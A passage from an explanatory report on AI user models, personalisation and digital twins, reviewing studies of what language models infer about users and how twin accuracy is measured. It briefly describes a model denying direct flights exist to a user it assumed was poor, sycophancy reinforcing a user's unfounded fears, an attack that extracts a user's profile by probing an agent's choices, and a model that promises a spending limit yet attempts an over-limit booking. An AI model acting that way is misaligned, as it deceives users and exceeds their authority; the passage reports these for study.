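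### What a language model infers unasked

A language model can make similar inferences without a profile, because the conversation contains clues. *Language Models Model Us* reports that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic facts about people from their essays. This doesn't show that a model makes or uses such inferences in ordinary conversations, such as when a user asks for a recipe.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for these guesses inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user had a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. They added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of each conversation and trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B's internal activity at that point.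 The probes identified the attribute in 94% to 98% of conversations not used to train them.

Chen and colleagues also changed the activity to see whether the answers changed with it. They trained a second set of probes on activity at the end of the user's last message and used them to push the model towards one group and then another, such as "older adult" and then "adolescent". For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. GPT-4 matched the two answers to the right groups for 93% to 100% of the questions. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers pushed it towards low socioeconomic status for the user, its answer was that there were no direct flights.

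They then built a dashboard that showed users the four attributes during a chat and let them change the values. Nineteen people tried the system while planning a party outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over all turns, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women. One participant who asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives got an eight-day one after he lowered the socioeconomic status shown on the dashboard. Three found the answers more detailed when they set the gender to male. Most participants were students or researchers, and nineteen is too few to measure how common such effects are.

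Garg (2026) concludes in *How High Is 0.6?* that the probes' accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal user model. Garg trained a simple classifier on short word sequences from the same conversations, without looking inside any language model, and it reached 92% to 98% accuracy. The published accuracies of the first set of probes all fall within the classifier's margin of error. The imaginary users had been written to reveal their attributes, so those attributes were already in the text.

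His comparison doesn't cover the experiments that changed the model's internal activity. These are better evidence, because the answers changed while the text of the question stayed the same. But pushing a model towards "low status" shows only that it can respond to the push, not that it had formed such a view of anyone by itself. One incident in the dashboard study bears on whether models form such views. A male participant who had said nothing about his gender saw the dashboard classify him as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him.

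In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used a design less open to Garg's objection. They trained probes only on introductions that either stated an attribute outright ("Hello I am a 16-year-old...") or gave no information. They then applied the probes to conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. A probe that had learned only the words of the introductions would not connect miso soup with being Asian, so any such connection would have to come from the language model.

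The study tested three fairly small open models on 14,000 conversations assembled from templates. After conversations full of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified Gemma 2's user as Asian in 98.8% of cases, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. When the simulated user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. But when asked for a story about the user at a festival of their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Asking a model directly is therefore a poor way to find out what it assumes about its user.

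Topics sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. When a user stated one gender and then brought up interests associated with another, the probe assigned Llama's user the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. This is the same mistake as with the vegetarian meals. A man who asks about clothing design may be asking for his daughter or may just like clothes, so his own statement, like the name on the ticket, is much stronger evidence of his gender.

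Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct the models by pushing their activity towards the identity the user had stated. Pushing it towards "no information" worked badly and often made the stereotyped group appear in more answers. Replacing a system's assumption about Dana may therefore be easier than removing it. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes a hypothetical application that would at least show her the assumption, such as a chronic illness, beside the passing remark that had prompted it.

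### Agents, Sims and Assistants

Shah and White (2024), in *Agents Are Not Enough*, give user models a place of their own in a larger system, which has three kinds of component:

- **Agents** are narrow modules, each trained for one task, such as booking flights.
- **Sims** represent the user. Each is built from the person's profile, preferences and behaviour, and covers one aspect of their life, with its own privacy settings.
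- **Assistants** talk to the user, create and manage the Sims under the user's supervision, and call on Sims and Agents to get things done.

For Dana's trip, the Assistant would take her request, choose her work Sim and pass the job to a flight-booking Agent. If the Agent found only a 6 a.m. flight, it could query the Sim instead of Dana about whether that was acceptable. An Assistant is also an agent in the general sense, since it chooses which components to call to complete a task.

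Shah and White add that a Sim can also act, by dealing with an Agent on the user's behalf to complete a task. It is then more than a user model. When the Sim estimates a 0.8 probability that Dana would refuse a 6 a.m. flight, it is making a prediction, and the Assistant decides what to do with it. If the Sim itself replies "no, find something later", and the Agent searches again, the Sim has selected an action that changes what happens next. If it also chooses its replies to get Dana a better trip, it meets the working definition of an agent. It would also pass Kenton and colleagues' test if it stopped saying no after learning that a refusal now cancelled the whole booking.

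Prediction and action are closely linked in a simulated user, which acts by choosing what the person it simulates would most plausibly do next. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) defines the goal of user simulation as building an agent that can reproduce every action a specific person may take on a specific task with a specific system. Researchers use simulated users, such as the customer in τ-bench, to test and train other systems.

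A scaffold that sent the simulator's output to a real airline would make it act for Dana, but perhaps not in her interest. If she usually forgets to claim refunds for delayed flights, an accurate simulator would leave them unclaimed too, but she would want a Sim acting for her to claim the money. Developers of an acting Sim therefore have to decide whether it should do what Dana would do or what would serve her best, a choice they don't face with a profile that only makes predictions. Whether she has authorised it to do either depends on more than the quality of the model.

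### Separate profiles for separate parts of life

The Chicago hotel example shows why a person might need several Sims. Shah's SimGuide tests this idea with 47 planning tasks for nine invented users, who have 28 Sims between them. Each Sim contains weighted priorities, a communication style, and constraints that are hard (a plan must never break them) or soft (a plan may break them for a good reason). More than one Sim can apply to a task, and they may conflict.

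Shah formalises the best plan as the one that breaks no hard constraint and has the highest total of

(1 / rank of the Sim) × (weights of the priorities it satisfies − λ × number of soft constraints it breaks)

where λ sets how much a broken soft constraint counts. Suppose Dana's work Sim ranks first. It has a hard constraint to reach Seattle by 2 p.m. and gives a direct flight a weight of 0.6. Her family Sim ranks second. It gives a fare under $250 a weight of 0.8 and has a soft constraint against leaving before 8 a.m. With λ = 0.5, three direct flights score as follows.

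| Flight | Work Sim | Family Sim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves 6 a.m., arrives 9 a.m., $240 | 0.6 | (0.8 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Leaves 10 a.m., arrives 1 p.m., $280 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Leaves 1 p.m., arrives 4 p.m., $200 | Breaks the hard constraint | Not needed | Excluded |

The early flight wins. If λ were 1, the early flight's total would fall to 0.5 and the 10 a.m. flight would win, so someone has to choose λ as well as write the Sims. The language models in the experiment got the Sims in the prompt, with an instruction to resolve conflicts in order of priority, and did not calculate these totals.

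Shah compared six ways of describing the user. A second language model scored each plan from 0 to 1 on how well it fit the user's preferences.

| Information about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.353 | 0.461 | 0.535 |
| Five retrieved past decisions | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.810 |
| Separate Sims, no rule for conflicts | 0.501 | 0.722 | 0.887 |
| One flat profile with the same content | 0.605 | 0.764 | 0.924 |
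| Separate Sims with a rule for conflicts | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.954 |
| The same, with an example of each constraint in use | 0.804 | 0.856 | 0.956 |

Separate Sims with the rule beat retrieved memories by 0.14 to 0.21 on all three models. Their lead over a flat profile was smaller, and the lead on Llama (0.105) was the only one above the smallest difference Shah thinks the test can detect. The examples also made a clear difference only on Llama. Claude already had a perfect score on 35 of the 47 tasks without the examples, so the test had little room to show an improvement.

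Without the rule for conflicts, separate Sims did worse than the flat profile on every model, by 0.04 to 0.10. Shah concludes that separating the contexts and ranking them each contribute independently, but these scores don't support that for separation. Dividing up Dana's preferences seems to help only when the agent also knows which part of her life takes priority. Shah didn't test a flat profile with a rule for conflicts, so the rule alone might account for most of the gain.

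The users were also easier to model than real people, because Shah wrote their constraints and priorities out neatly. With a real person, a system might have to infer these from three years of bookings, some of which were for guests. The judge is another weakness, since its scores differed from a second judge's by 0.3 on average. This should affect comparisons between profiles on the same model less than it affects the absolute scores.

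### Benefits and harms

Kirk and colleagues list the benefits claimed for personalisation. A personalised system should need fewer instructions and give more useful answers, such as explanations at a student's level or advice that fits a client's budget. It could serve people whose dialect or disability a standard model handles badly. It could also accommodate different values, unlike a system they cite that described mostly Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like. Users may feel more in control of a system they have shaped, or feel that it understands them.

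SimGuide offers some support for the claim about usefulness, since every kind of profile raised the scores considerably. But Shah designed the tasks so that a correct plan needed information missing from the request, which guarantees a large benefit. Dana's profile would add nothing to a request such as "what time is it in Seattle?"

Kirk and colleagues pair many of the benefits with risks, because the same property can produce both. Users may come to depend on a more useful system, and they may disclose more to one that seems to understand them. The paper doesn't rank the risks by likelihood or severity, but it does expect profiling to be more likely when a system infers traits, and selection bias to be stronger when it learns from explicit ratings.

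#### Agreeing with the user

Language models already tend to reflect the opinions in a prompt, which is known as sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues argue that personalisation increases the risk that people hear only what confirms their beliefs. This can easily happen with a preference vector. If Dana gives high ratings to answers that agree with her view that connecting flights always go wrong, the system learns to favour answers that agree with her, just as it learned to favour departures after 8 a.m. An inference that the system doesn't state can cause similar harm. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that infers that its user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears.

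#### Inferring private facts

A system can hold sensitive information that its user never disclosed, and the information may be wrong. If the company concluded from three meals that Dana belonged to a religion that forbids meat, deleting what she had typed into her profile would not remove that conclusion. In the dashboard study, seven of the 19 participants raised privacy concerns and five were uncomfortable seeing the system's inferences about them. The participants still strongly wanted to see the user model, with an average rating of 6.1 out of 7.

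Other people may also be able to extract the information. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack that needs no access to stored records. The attacker sends an agent a request that leaves some choice open, sees what it picks, and forms a hypothesis about the user that would explain the choice. The attacker then uses further requests to test that hypothesis against alternatives. Someone with access to Dana's booking agent could ask it to arrange several dinners without mentioning food, and see whether it kept choosing vegetarian restaurants.

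#### Tailored persuasion

Kirk and colleagues include persuading people towards political views or brands among the malicious uses of personalised models. The company could also use the numbers that help it serve Dana to sell to her. Her vector has −0.02 per dollar and −1.5 for an early departure, which implies that she would pay up to $75 more to avoid the early flight. The company could use this to show her the 10 a.m. flight first, add $30 to its price, or remind her that a 6 a.m. departure means getting up at three. All of these uses work with the same user model, so inspecting the model alone would not reveal which one the company had chosen.

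The Hawaii answer in Chen and colleagues' experiment is more worrying in one respect, because no one had told the model to persuade anyone. Changing its assumption about the user's status was enough to make it deny that direct flights existed. A customer who saw only that answer would have had no reason to suspect that other people got a different one.

#### Fixing preferences too early

People who build user models often assume that users already know what they want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with the help of an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could state a preference right away or first ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after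 an explanation.

Researchers also tested five language models on simulated shoppers who begin with few preferences and form more as the agent shows or explains things. A test counted as a success if the shopper ended up with the right item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that item 94.3% of the time when it was given all the preferences at the start, but the shopper and model together succeeded only 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation. No model exceeded 56% on clothes, films or books. The agents could usually search well enough, but they didn't teach the shoppers enough to recognise what they wanted.

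None of this tests whether personalisation stops preferences from developing, because the simulated shoppers never change their minds once they have formed a preference. The vegetarian meals suggest one way it could happen. Suppose the company acts on its estimate of 0.83 and preselects the vegetarian meal on Dana's next flight. She doesn't notice, or doesn't mind, and leaves it. If the system counts this as a fourth order and uses the same probabilities, its estimate rises to 0.95, although the order was largely a result of the preselection. Dana may get used to the meal, or never find out that she would have preferred another.

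The company could avoid the false evidence by not counting meals that its own software selected. It could also leave Dana's diet as "unknown" until she states it, and occasionally show her options that her profile would rule out. That would make the profile slightly worse at predicting her next order, so a company that judged its user models only by their predictions would have little reason to do it.

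## Whether a model of a user is a simulation of the person

A digital twin is a user model that answers new questions, or acts, as one particular person would. Suppose the travel company builds one of Dana by interviewing her for two hours and putting the transcript into a language model's prompt, with an instruction to answer as she would. The company then announces that it can simulate her. This claim could mean five different things, and each needs its own evidence.

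| Claim about Dana's twin | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It predicts her answers | Her own answers to the same questions, and a comparison with guesses that use nothing about her |
| It passes for her | People who know her cannot tell its messages from hers |
| It reproduces the processes behind her behaviour | Its answers change when hers would change, and for the same reasons |
| It has experiences or moral standing | A theory of which systems have experiences, and facts about how the twin works |
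| It may speak for her | Her permission, with its limits and a way to withdraw it |

A system can satisfy one claim and fail the others. The two numbers in Dana's preference vector might predict most of her bookings, but they would never fool her sister, and they give the system no right to cancel Dana's flight. A fraudster with Dana's old messages might fool her sister for ten minutes without knowing how Dana would vote or having any right to cancel the flight.

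### Predicting the person's answers

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question again later. Researchers measure how often they do, which is called test-retest consistency, and divide a digital twin's accuracy by it. This ratio can be high even if the twin uses no information about the person.

Suppose the company asks 1,000 customers whether they would take a train for a journey of under three hours. 70% say yes, and when asked again two weeks later, 80% give the same answer. A program that always guesses "yes" is right about 70% of the customers, and dividing that by their 80% consistency gives 87.5%. The company could advertise that its program predicts customers 87.5% as well as they predict themselves, although it gives the same answer for everyone and is wrong about all 300 people who said no.

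A fairer score measures how much of the distance between that guess and the customers' own consistency a twin covers:

(twin's accuracy − accuracy of the common answer) / (retest consistency − accuracy of the common answer)

The program that always guesses "yes" scores 0, and a twin that was right 75% of the time would score 0.5. The usual ratio would only rise from 87.5% for the program to about 94% for the twin.

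A program's accuracy can also exceed a person's retest consistency. If Dana says yes with a probability of 0.9 on any given day, her answers on two days match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A program that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, so the ratio of its accuracy to her consistency is about 110%.

#### Interviews with 1,052 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer asked each participant about their life and opinions for about two hours. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, along with a personality questionnaire and five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

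The study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure expresses agreement as a share of the participants' own consistency, not as a raw rate. In late 2026, Park and colleagues published a revision that used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported the comparisons needed to interpret such a ratio. They hid each target question from the model and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their accuracy figures.

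| Source of the prediction | Accuracy on the survey | Divided by retest consistency | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The interviews therefore add information about individuals, though much less than a ratio of 92% suggests. If anything, the comparison puts the twins at a slight disadvantage, because the most common answer comes from the participants' own data, which the model didn't have.

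In the economic games, however, a two-hour interview and a long survey did not help the model predict how generous or trusting a particular person would be with money. The twins with both kinds of data had an error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

#### 500 questions and no common answer

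For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They used most of the answers to build models of the participants, called twins, and held back the answers from experiments on biases in judgement and a study of prices. The twins predicted the held-back answers with 71.72% accuracy, which is 87.67% of the participants' own consistency of 81.72%. The program that always guesses "yes" has almost exactly the same ratio.

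The only baseline was random guessing, which scored as high as 59.17% because the scoring gives partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. Random guessing reaches 72% of participants' consistency. Without a comparison with the average answer, or with a twin built only from demographics, the result does not show how much the 500 questions contributed.

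Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team that includes several of the same researchers, made the missing comparisons in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
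| None, random guessing | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to the 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between full twins and demographic twins was not statistically significant. The correlation measures whether people who score higher than others on an outcome have twins that also score higher. Personal data improved the correlation more than the accuracy, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

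Park and colleagues originally reported a much higher correlation, partly because they calculated it across questions instead of across people. Suppose every customer rates free wifi 5 and a lost suitcase 1. A program that gives everyone those two ratings has a perfect correlation across the questions, but its ratings don't distinguish one customer from another.

Matching a group's answers is easier than matching each member's. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answer was about as close to the human average as the average from a poll of ten people would be. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, found a similar pattern when they tested new AI product ideas on office workers and their twins, and described the twins as "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise".

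#### Why the results differ

Park and colleagues checked whether their twins had the same problem. They compared each twin with the person and with a generic twin built with no information about the person. Demographic twins agreed with the generic twin 75% of the time and with the person only 61% of the time. Twins with interview and survey data showed the reverse, agreeing with the generic twin 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

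One explanation is that they used a newer language model. Another is that their target questions were closer to the information the twins were given. They estimate that the interview contains the answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, often far from anything in the original 500 questions. Because the two studies differ in both respects, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered more.

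Results from Germany support the second explanation. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running national panel, using over 900 questions and answers per person. On 183 questions they held back, the best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' study. They used open models, and the target questions came from the same panel as the twins' data. It is probably easier to predict which appliances a household owns from other facts about it than to predict a person's response to a new privacy dilemma from a personality test.

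In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models a much less direct source of information about people, their Facebook posts, and had the models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. They compared the results with two baselines: answers drawn from the general population's scores, and the model's answers without any posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and longer selections of posts did not reliably reduce the error.

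Results were especially poor for people with extreme scores. If most people score near 3 for extraversion on a scale from 1 to 5, a twin that always scores 3 has a small average error but is wrong by 1.8 points about someone who scores 1.2. Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models people's actual personality scores instead of their posts. GPT-4 then gave fairly consistent answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism, so part of the difficulty lies in inferring personality from posts. They tested models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and a current model might infer more.

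### Passing for the person

A digital twin can match a person's questionnaire answers without being able to imitate their writing style. In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested an ability between these two by showing models a person's past messages and asking them to pick that person's real reply from four options. On a subset of the test, GPT-5 chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 66% for the majority vote of human judges and 25% for chance. Models did best on questions that depended on vocabulary or opinions and worst on those that depended on tone or memory.

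The Personal Imitation Game tests whether a player can pass for a particular person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) adapted it from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. An interrogator exchanges text messages with two anonymous players for up to ten minutes, then must decide which one is a person they know and which is imitating that person.

Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors from ten years of private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues acted as interrogators, and they correctly chose the author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten more rounds, interrogators compared the system with a friend imitating the author, and they chose the system in seven. Neither result differs significantly from chance.

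The author's friends may still be able to tell the difference. A 95% confidence interval around 13 out of 20 runs from about 43% to 82%, so they may be guessing or may usually be right. Even if friends could identify the author 70% of the time, a 20-round test would fail to detect this more than half the time. Wellyanto and colleagues say that their study could detect only large effects, and they present the game itself as their contribution.

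The rules also made impersonation easier. Players discussed an assigned problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask personal questions like "what did I give you for your birthday?" This ban kept a single question from deciding the round, but it also excluded the kind of question Dana's sister would ask if a message seemed odd, so success under these rules is mostly evidence of a convincing style.

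Passing also depends on who is judging. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which a volunteer's acquaintances ranked possible replies by plausibility. The methods for simulating the volunteer failed when acquaintances judged but did far better with strangers. Fine-tuning a model on the volunteer's messages captured their everyday style better, while looking up old messages captured their opinions better. The method that makes a twin of Dana more convincing may therefore not be the one that makes it more accurate.

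### Reproducing the person's processes

Even perfect predictions would not show that a twin works in the same way as the person. Two children can both answer that 7 × 8 = 56, one from memory and the other by adding up sevens. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a limited length. It could hold any of these conversations, but only by looking up replies that its programmers had thought of.

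Park and colleagues' twins show that a person and a model can reach the same answer in different ways. One survey question is whether the person has a supervisor at work. A participant without one answers "no" from experience. If her interview mentions only that she is a full-time student, the model also answers "no", because it infers from general knowledge about students that she probably has no job and therefore no supervisor.

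Differences in process become visible where they lead to different answers. Toubia and colleagues found several such cases:

- **Known facts.** The researchers showed people a high or low number before asking how many African countries belong to the United Nations. This usually pulls people's guesses towards the number. 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, whichever number they saw.
- **Vaccines.** A flu kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins.
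- **Repeated guesses.** In a task where the best strategy is to choose the likelier result every time, about 30% of people did so. All the twins did.

The twins seem to combine a person's profile with knowledge and habits of reasoning that the person may not have. Better self-reports did not solve this in Park and colleagues' study, where the twins' choices in economic games were still closer than people's choices to those that earn the most money.

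A twin may also make human mistakes without reproducing a human process. Toubia and colleagues' twins showed some well-known biases, such as a greater willingness to take risks when the same options are described as losses. But psychologists have spent decades writing about the experiments that show these biases, so a language model may have learned the usual results from its training text. Peng and colleagues raise this concern about the earlier twin studies.

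A better test is to change the reason for a behaviour and see whether the twin's predictions still match the person's choices. Moving the lamp worked the same way, distinguishing a robot that followed the lamp from one that sought the charger. Suppose Dana avoids early flights because she takes her daughter to school at eight. A twin with the rule "dislikes early departures" predicts her choices well for months. In the school holidays, she would take a 6 a.m. flight to save $40, but the twin would still predict that she'd refuse it. A twin that included her reason would predict that she'd take it.

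A twin can meet this standard without copying every neuron. It might reproduce how Dana weighs money against time with her daughter, but not how her brain does it. Anyone who claims that a twin reproduces a person's processes therefore has to say which processes and in how much detail. Kinzinger and Hartmann accept that every digital twin is a lossy representation, meant to be realistic enough to be useful.

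### Experiences and moral standing

Whether a twin could have experiences depends partly on what experiences are. *Functionalists* define a mental state by the role it plays. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince, protect the injured part and want the feeling to stop. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that creatures with very different bodies, such as people and octopuses, could share this state. If functionalism is right, a suitable computer could be in pain too.

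In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), David Chalmers imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes. If experience depended on biological material, it would have to fade or vanish at some point while the person went on sincerely describing vivid colours and pains. Chalmers found this implausible and concluded that a system with the same fine-grained organisation as a brain would have the same experiences.

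John Searle had objected to such conclusions in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and that there is no more reason to think a simulated mind would understand or feel anything. Functionalists can reply that simulation does preserve some things, since a simulated game of chess is still a game of chess. The two sides disagree about whether a mind is more like rain or chess, and a survey of twins and their owners could not settle that question.

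Even if Chalmers's argument is sound, it gives little support to the claim that Dana's twin has her experiences. It applies to a system that preserves the organisation of her brain, whereas her twin contains a transcript and a general language model. A functionalist would need evidence that the twin reproduces the relevant processes, and studies of such twins mostly suggest that it doesn't.

The language model, or the character it produces, might still have experiences. That would be a reason to treat the twin with some care, since most moral theories give weight to anything that can suffer. But the same model can play Dana in one call and her neighbour in the next, so playing Dana would not make its experiences hers.

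Asking the twin whether it has experiences wouldn't help. Dana would say that she feels pain and doesn't want to die, so an accurate twin would give the same answers whether or not it feels anything. The better a twin predicts her answers, the less evidence its answers provide about whether it has experiences.

#### Nonperson predicates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, suggested in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) that a very powerful AI trying to predict a human being might build a model so detailed that the model was itself a person. The AI might run many such models to compare hypotheses, then delete them. If the models were people, the AI would be creating and killing them, and some might suffer while they ran, even though its only aim was prediction.

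Yudkowsky argued that an AI could avoid creating people inside its models without a complete theory of consciousness. It would need only a *nonperson predicate*, a test that examines a computation and returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The test may return "don't know" for a harmless program, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for a person. The AI would run only the models that passed, so it would not have to decide the difficult cases.

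A useful test is hard to design because "don't know" is always a safe result. A test that always returned it would never clear a person, but it would also prohibit a pocket calculator. A test that cleared only very simple programs would allow Dana's two-number preference vector and the table of fares, but not a simulation of every neuron in her brain. Twins that run on language models fall between these extremes, and researchers have no agreed test that would clear them.

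The interview results suggest that useful predictions need far less detail than Yudkowsky feared. Park and colleagues removed 80% of each transcript at random, leaving about 1,300 words, and survey accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A company that wants to know whether Dana prefers trains has no reason to simulate her brain. But Yudkowsky was concerned with a system that tries to predict people as accurately as possible, and nobody knows how much detail the last few percentage points of accuracy would require.

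### Speaking for the person

In an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Park likens the twins to a good friend or a therapist who can predict how someone would answer. A friend who is always right about Dana's taste in hotels still can't sign a contract for her without her permission. Dana could also authorise a simple script to accept any direct flight under $300, and it would act for her within that limit even though it represents almost nothing about her. A model's accuracy helps her decide whether to let it act for her, but she still has to give permission.

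#### Consent

Someone who agrees to have a twin built may have agreed to only some uses of it. Park and colleagues' participants agreed to academic research, and the researchers say that nobody will use the interviews or simulations commercially. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, but its products cannot use these participants' interviews or simulations. If Dana agreed to an interview that would "improve our recommendations", she did not agree to let the company negotiate with airlines in her name or sell her twin's opinions to a market research firm.

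Other people may also have a claim on a twin built from private messages, because it contains the words of everyone who wrote to the person. Wellyanto and colleagues report that when commercial assistants began connecting to personal message archives, the strongest public objection to one such product was made on behalf of correspondents who had never agreed to it. Scientific American describes people who gave ChatGPT the texts of dead relatives and then held conversations in which its replies closely resembled the relatives' voices. The dead cannot consent to this or correct what the program says.

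#### Change over time

A twin is a record of someone at a particular time. Park and colleagues compared their participants' consistency over two weeks with reliability estimates from national surveys that questioned the same people every two years. The two-week figure was higher for 108 of the 131 shared questions. The researchers had expected this because attitudes have more time to change over two years.

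Suppose Dana changes her mind on 5% of topics each year and never changes back. After five years she will disagree with her original interview on about 23% of topics, and the twin cannot identify which ones. The company could interview her again, but it would have to decide how often, and what to do with contracts that an outdated twin had accepted. A single accuracy score from the week the company built the twin would not help with either decision.

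#### Trust in a twin one helped to make

Dana could take part in the design by correcting a description of herself, though this may not solve these problems. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in Britain. They completed a survey about their values, homes and attitudes, and a language model used their answers to write a description of each person. In an hour-long interview, each person corrected their description and tried out an agent that used it to answer questions about household energy. Afterwards, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five scenarios, such as whether an electricity company may delay charging their car.

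Most participants came to think that their agent represented them well, and some felt that it expressed their preferences better than they could themselves. When people and agents answered separately, their answers only partly agreed. The agents were more decisive and more abstract than the people, and much more like one another. Fell concludes that taking part can act as an "overtrust engine", because it increases people's confidence in an agent without revealing its errors.

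All 12 participants helped design their agent, so the study cannot show how much they would have trusted one they had no part in designing. The sample is also too small to estimate how often agents and people disagree. Still, the finding means that a company should not treat a customer's approval of her twin as proof of its accuracy. Similarity between agents could also cause harm that no individual customer would notice. If 100,000 agents all chose the same cheap hour to charge a car, they could create a new peak in demand, even though each owner had approved a sensible-sounding description.

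#### Twins that shape the person

Fell chose household energy partly because few people have settled views about it. When an owner agrees with her agent's output that she would accept delayed charging, she may be recognising a preference she already had or forming a new one. This makes it hard to define an accurate twin.

Burr, Enzer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Digital Twins*, make a general version of this argument about twins of physical systems such as road traffic. A navigation service that predicts clear roads and directs drivers to them changes the traffic it is predicting. They warn of *performative lock-in*, in which a system's measurements and interventions produce the reality it then measures. They see the greatest risk where the twin and its target are so closely connected that neither makes sense without the other. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure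 the effect on people.

The same thing could happen to a traveller. Dana, for example, might get used to the vegetarian meals the company preselected for her.

The effect would also distort measures of the twin's accuracy. Suppose the company has 100 yes-or-no questions on which Dana has no settled view, and that she and her twin would agree on 50 of them if they answered separately. If she sees the twin's answer first, and adopts it in half of the cases where she would have differed, they will agree on 75. The twin's score rises by 25 points, although it is no better at predicting what she would have answered on her own. To measure how well it predicts her, the company has to ask Dana before showing her the twin's answer.

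## How definitions decide which systems are tested, supervised and regulated

Researchers, legislators and standards bodies have written definitions for their own purposes. These definitions determine who tests a travel company's booking system and which laws apply to it, whether the company calls it an agent, an assistant or a bot. A system that meets one definition may fall outside another because it only sells flights, or because it asks the customer for approval.

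### Testing the model or the whole system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A travel company that builds on someone else's model may receive safety results for the model alone. Those results don't cover the company's own scaffold, which adds a booking tool, a payment tool and Dana's profile.

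*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared language models with and without executable tools, keeping the prompts, policies and output settings the same. Adding tools changed the models' safety record, and different models failed in different ways. The paper therefore scores what a model says, what it attempts and what happens as three separate risks.

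Suppose Dana sets a limit of $300. The model writes that it will respect the limit, then sends a command to book a $420 flight, which the payment processor rejects. A test that checks only the model's text or only the airline's database would miss the attempt, which appears only in the log of tool calls. The study simulated one domain, so it shows that such gaps between text and tool calls can occur, but not how common they are in booking systems.

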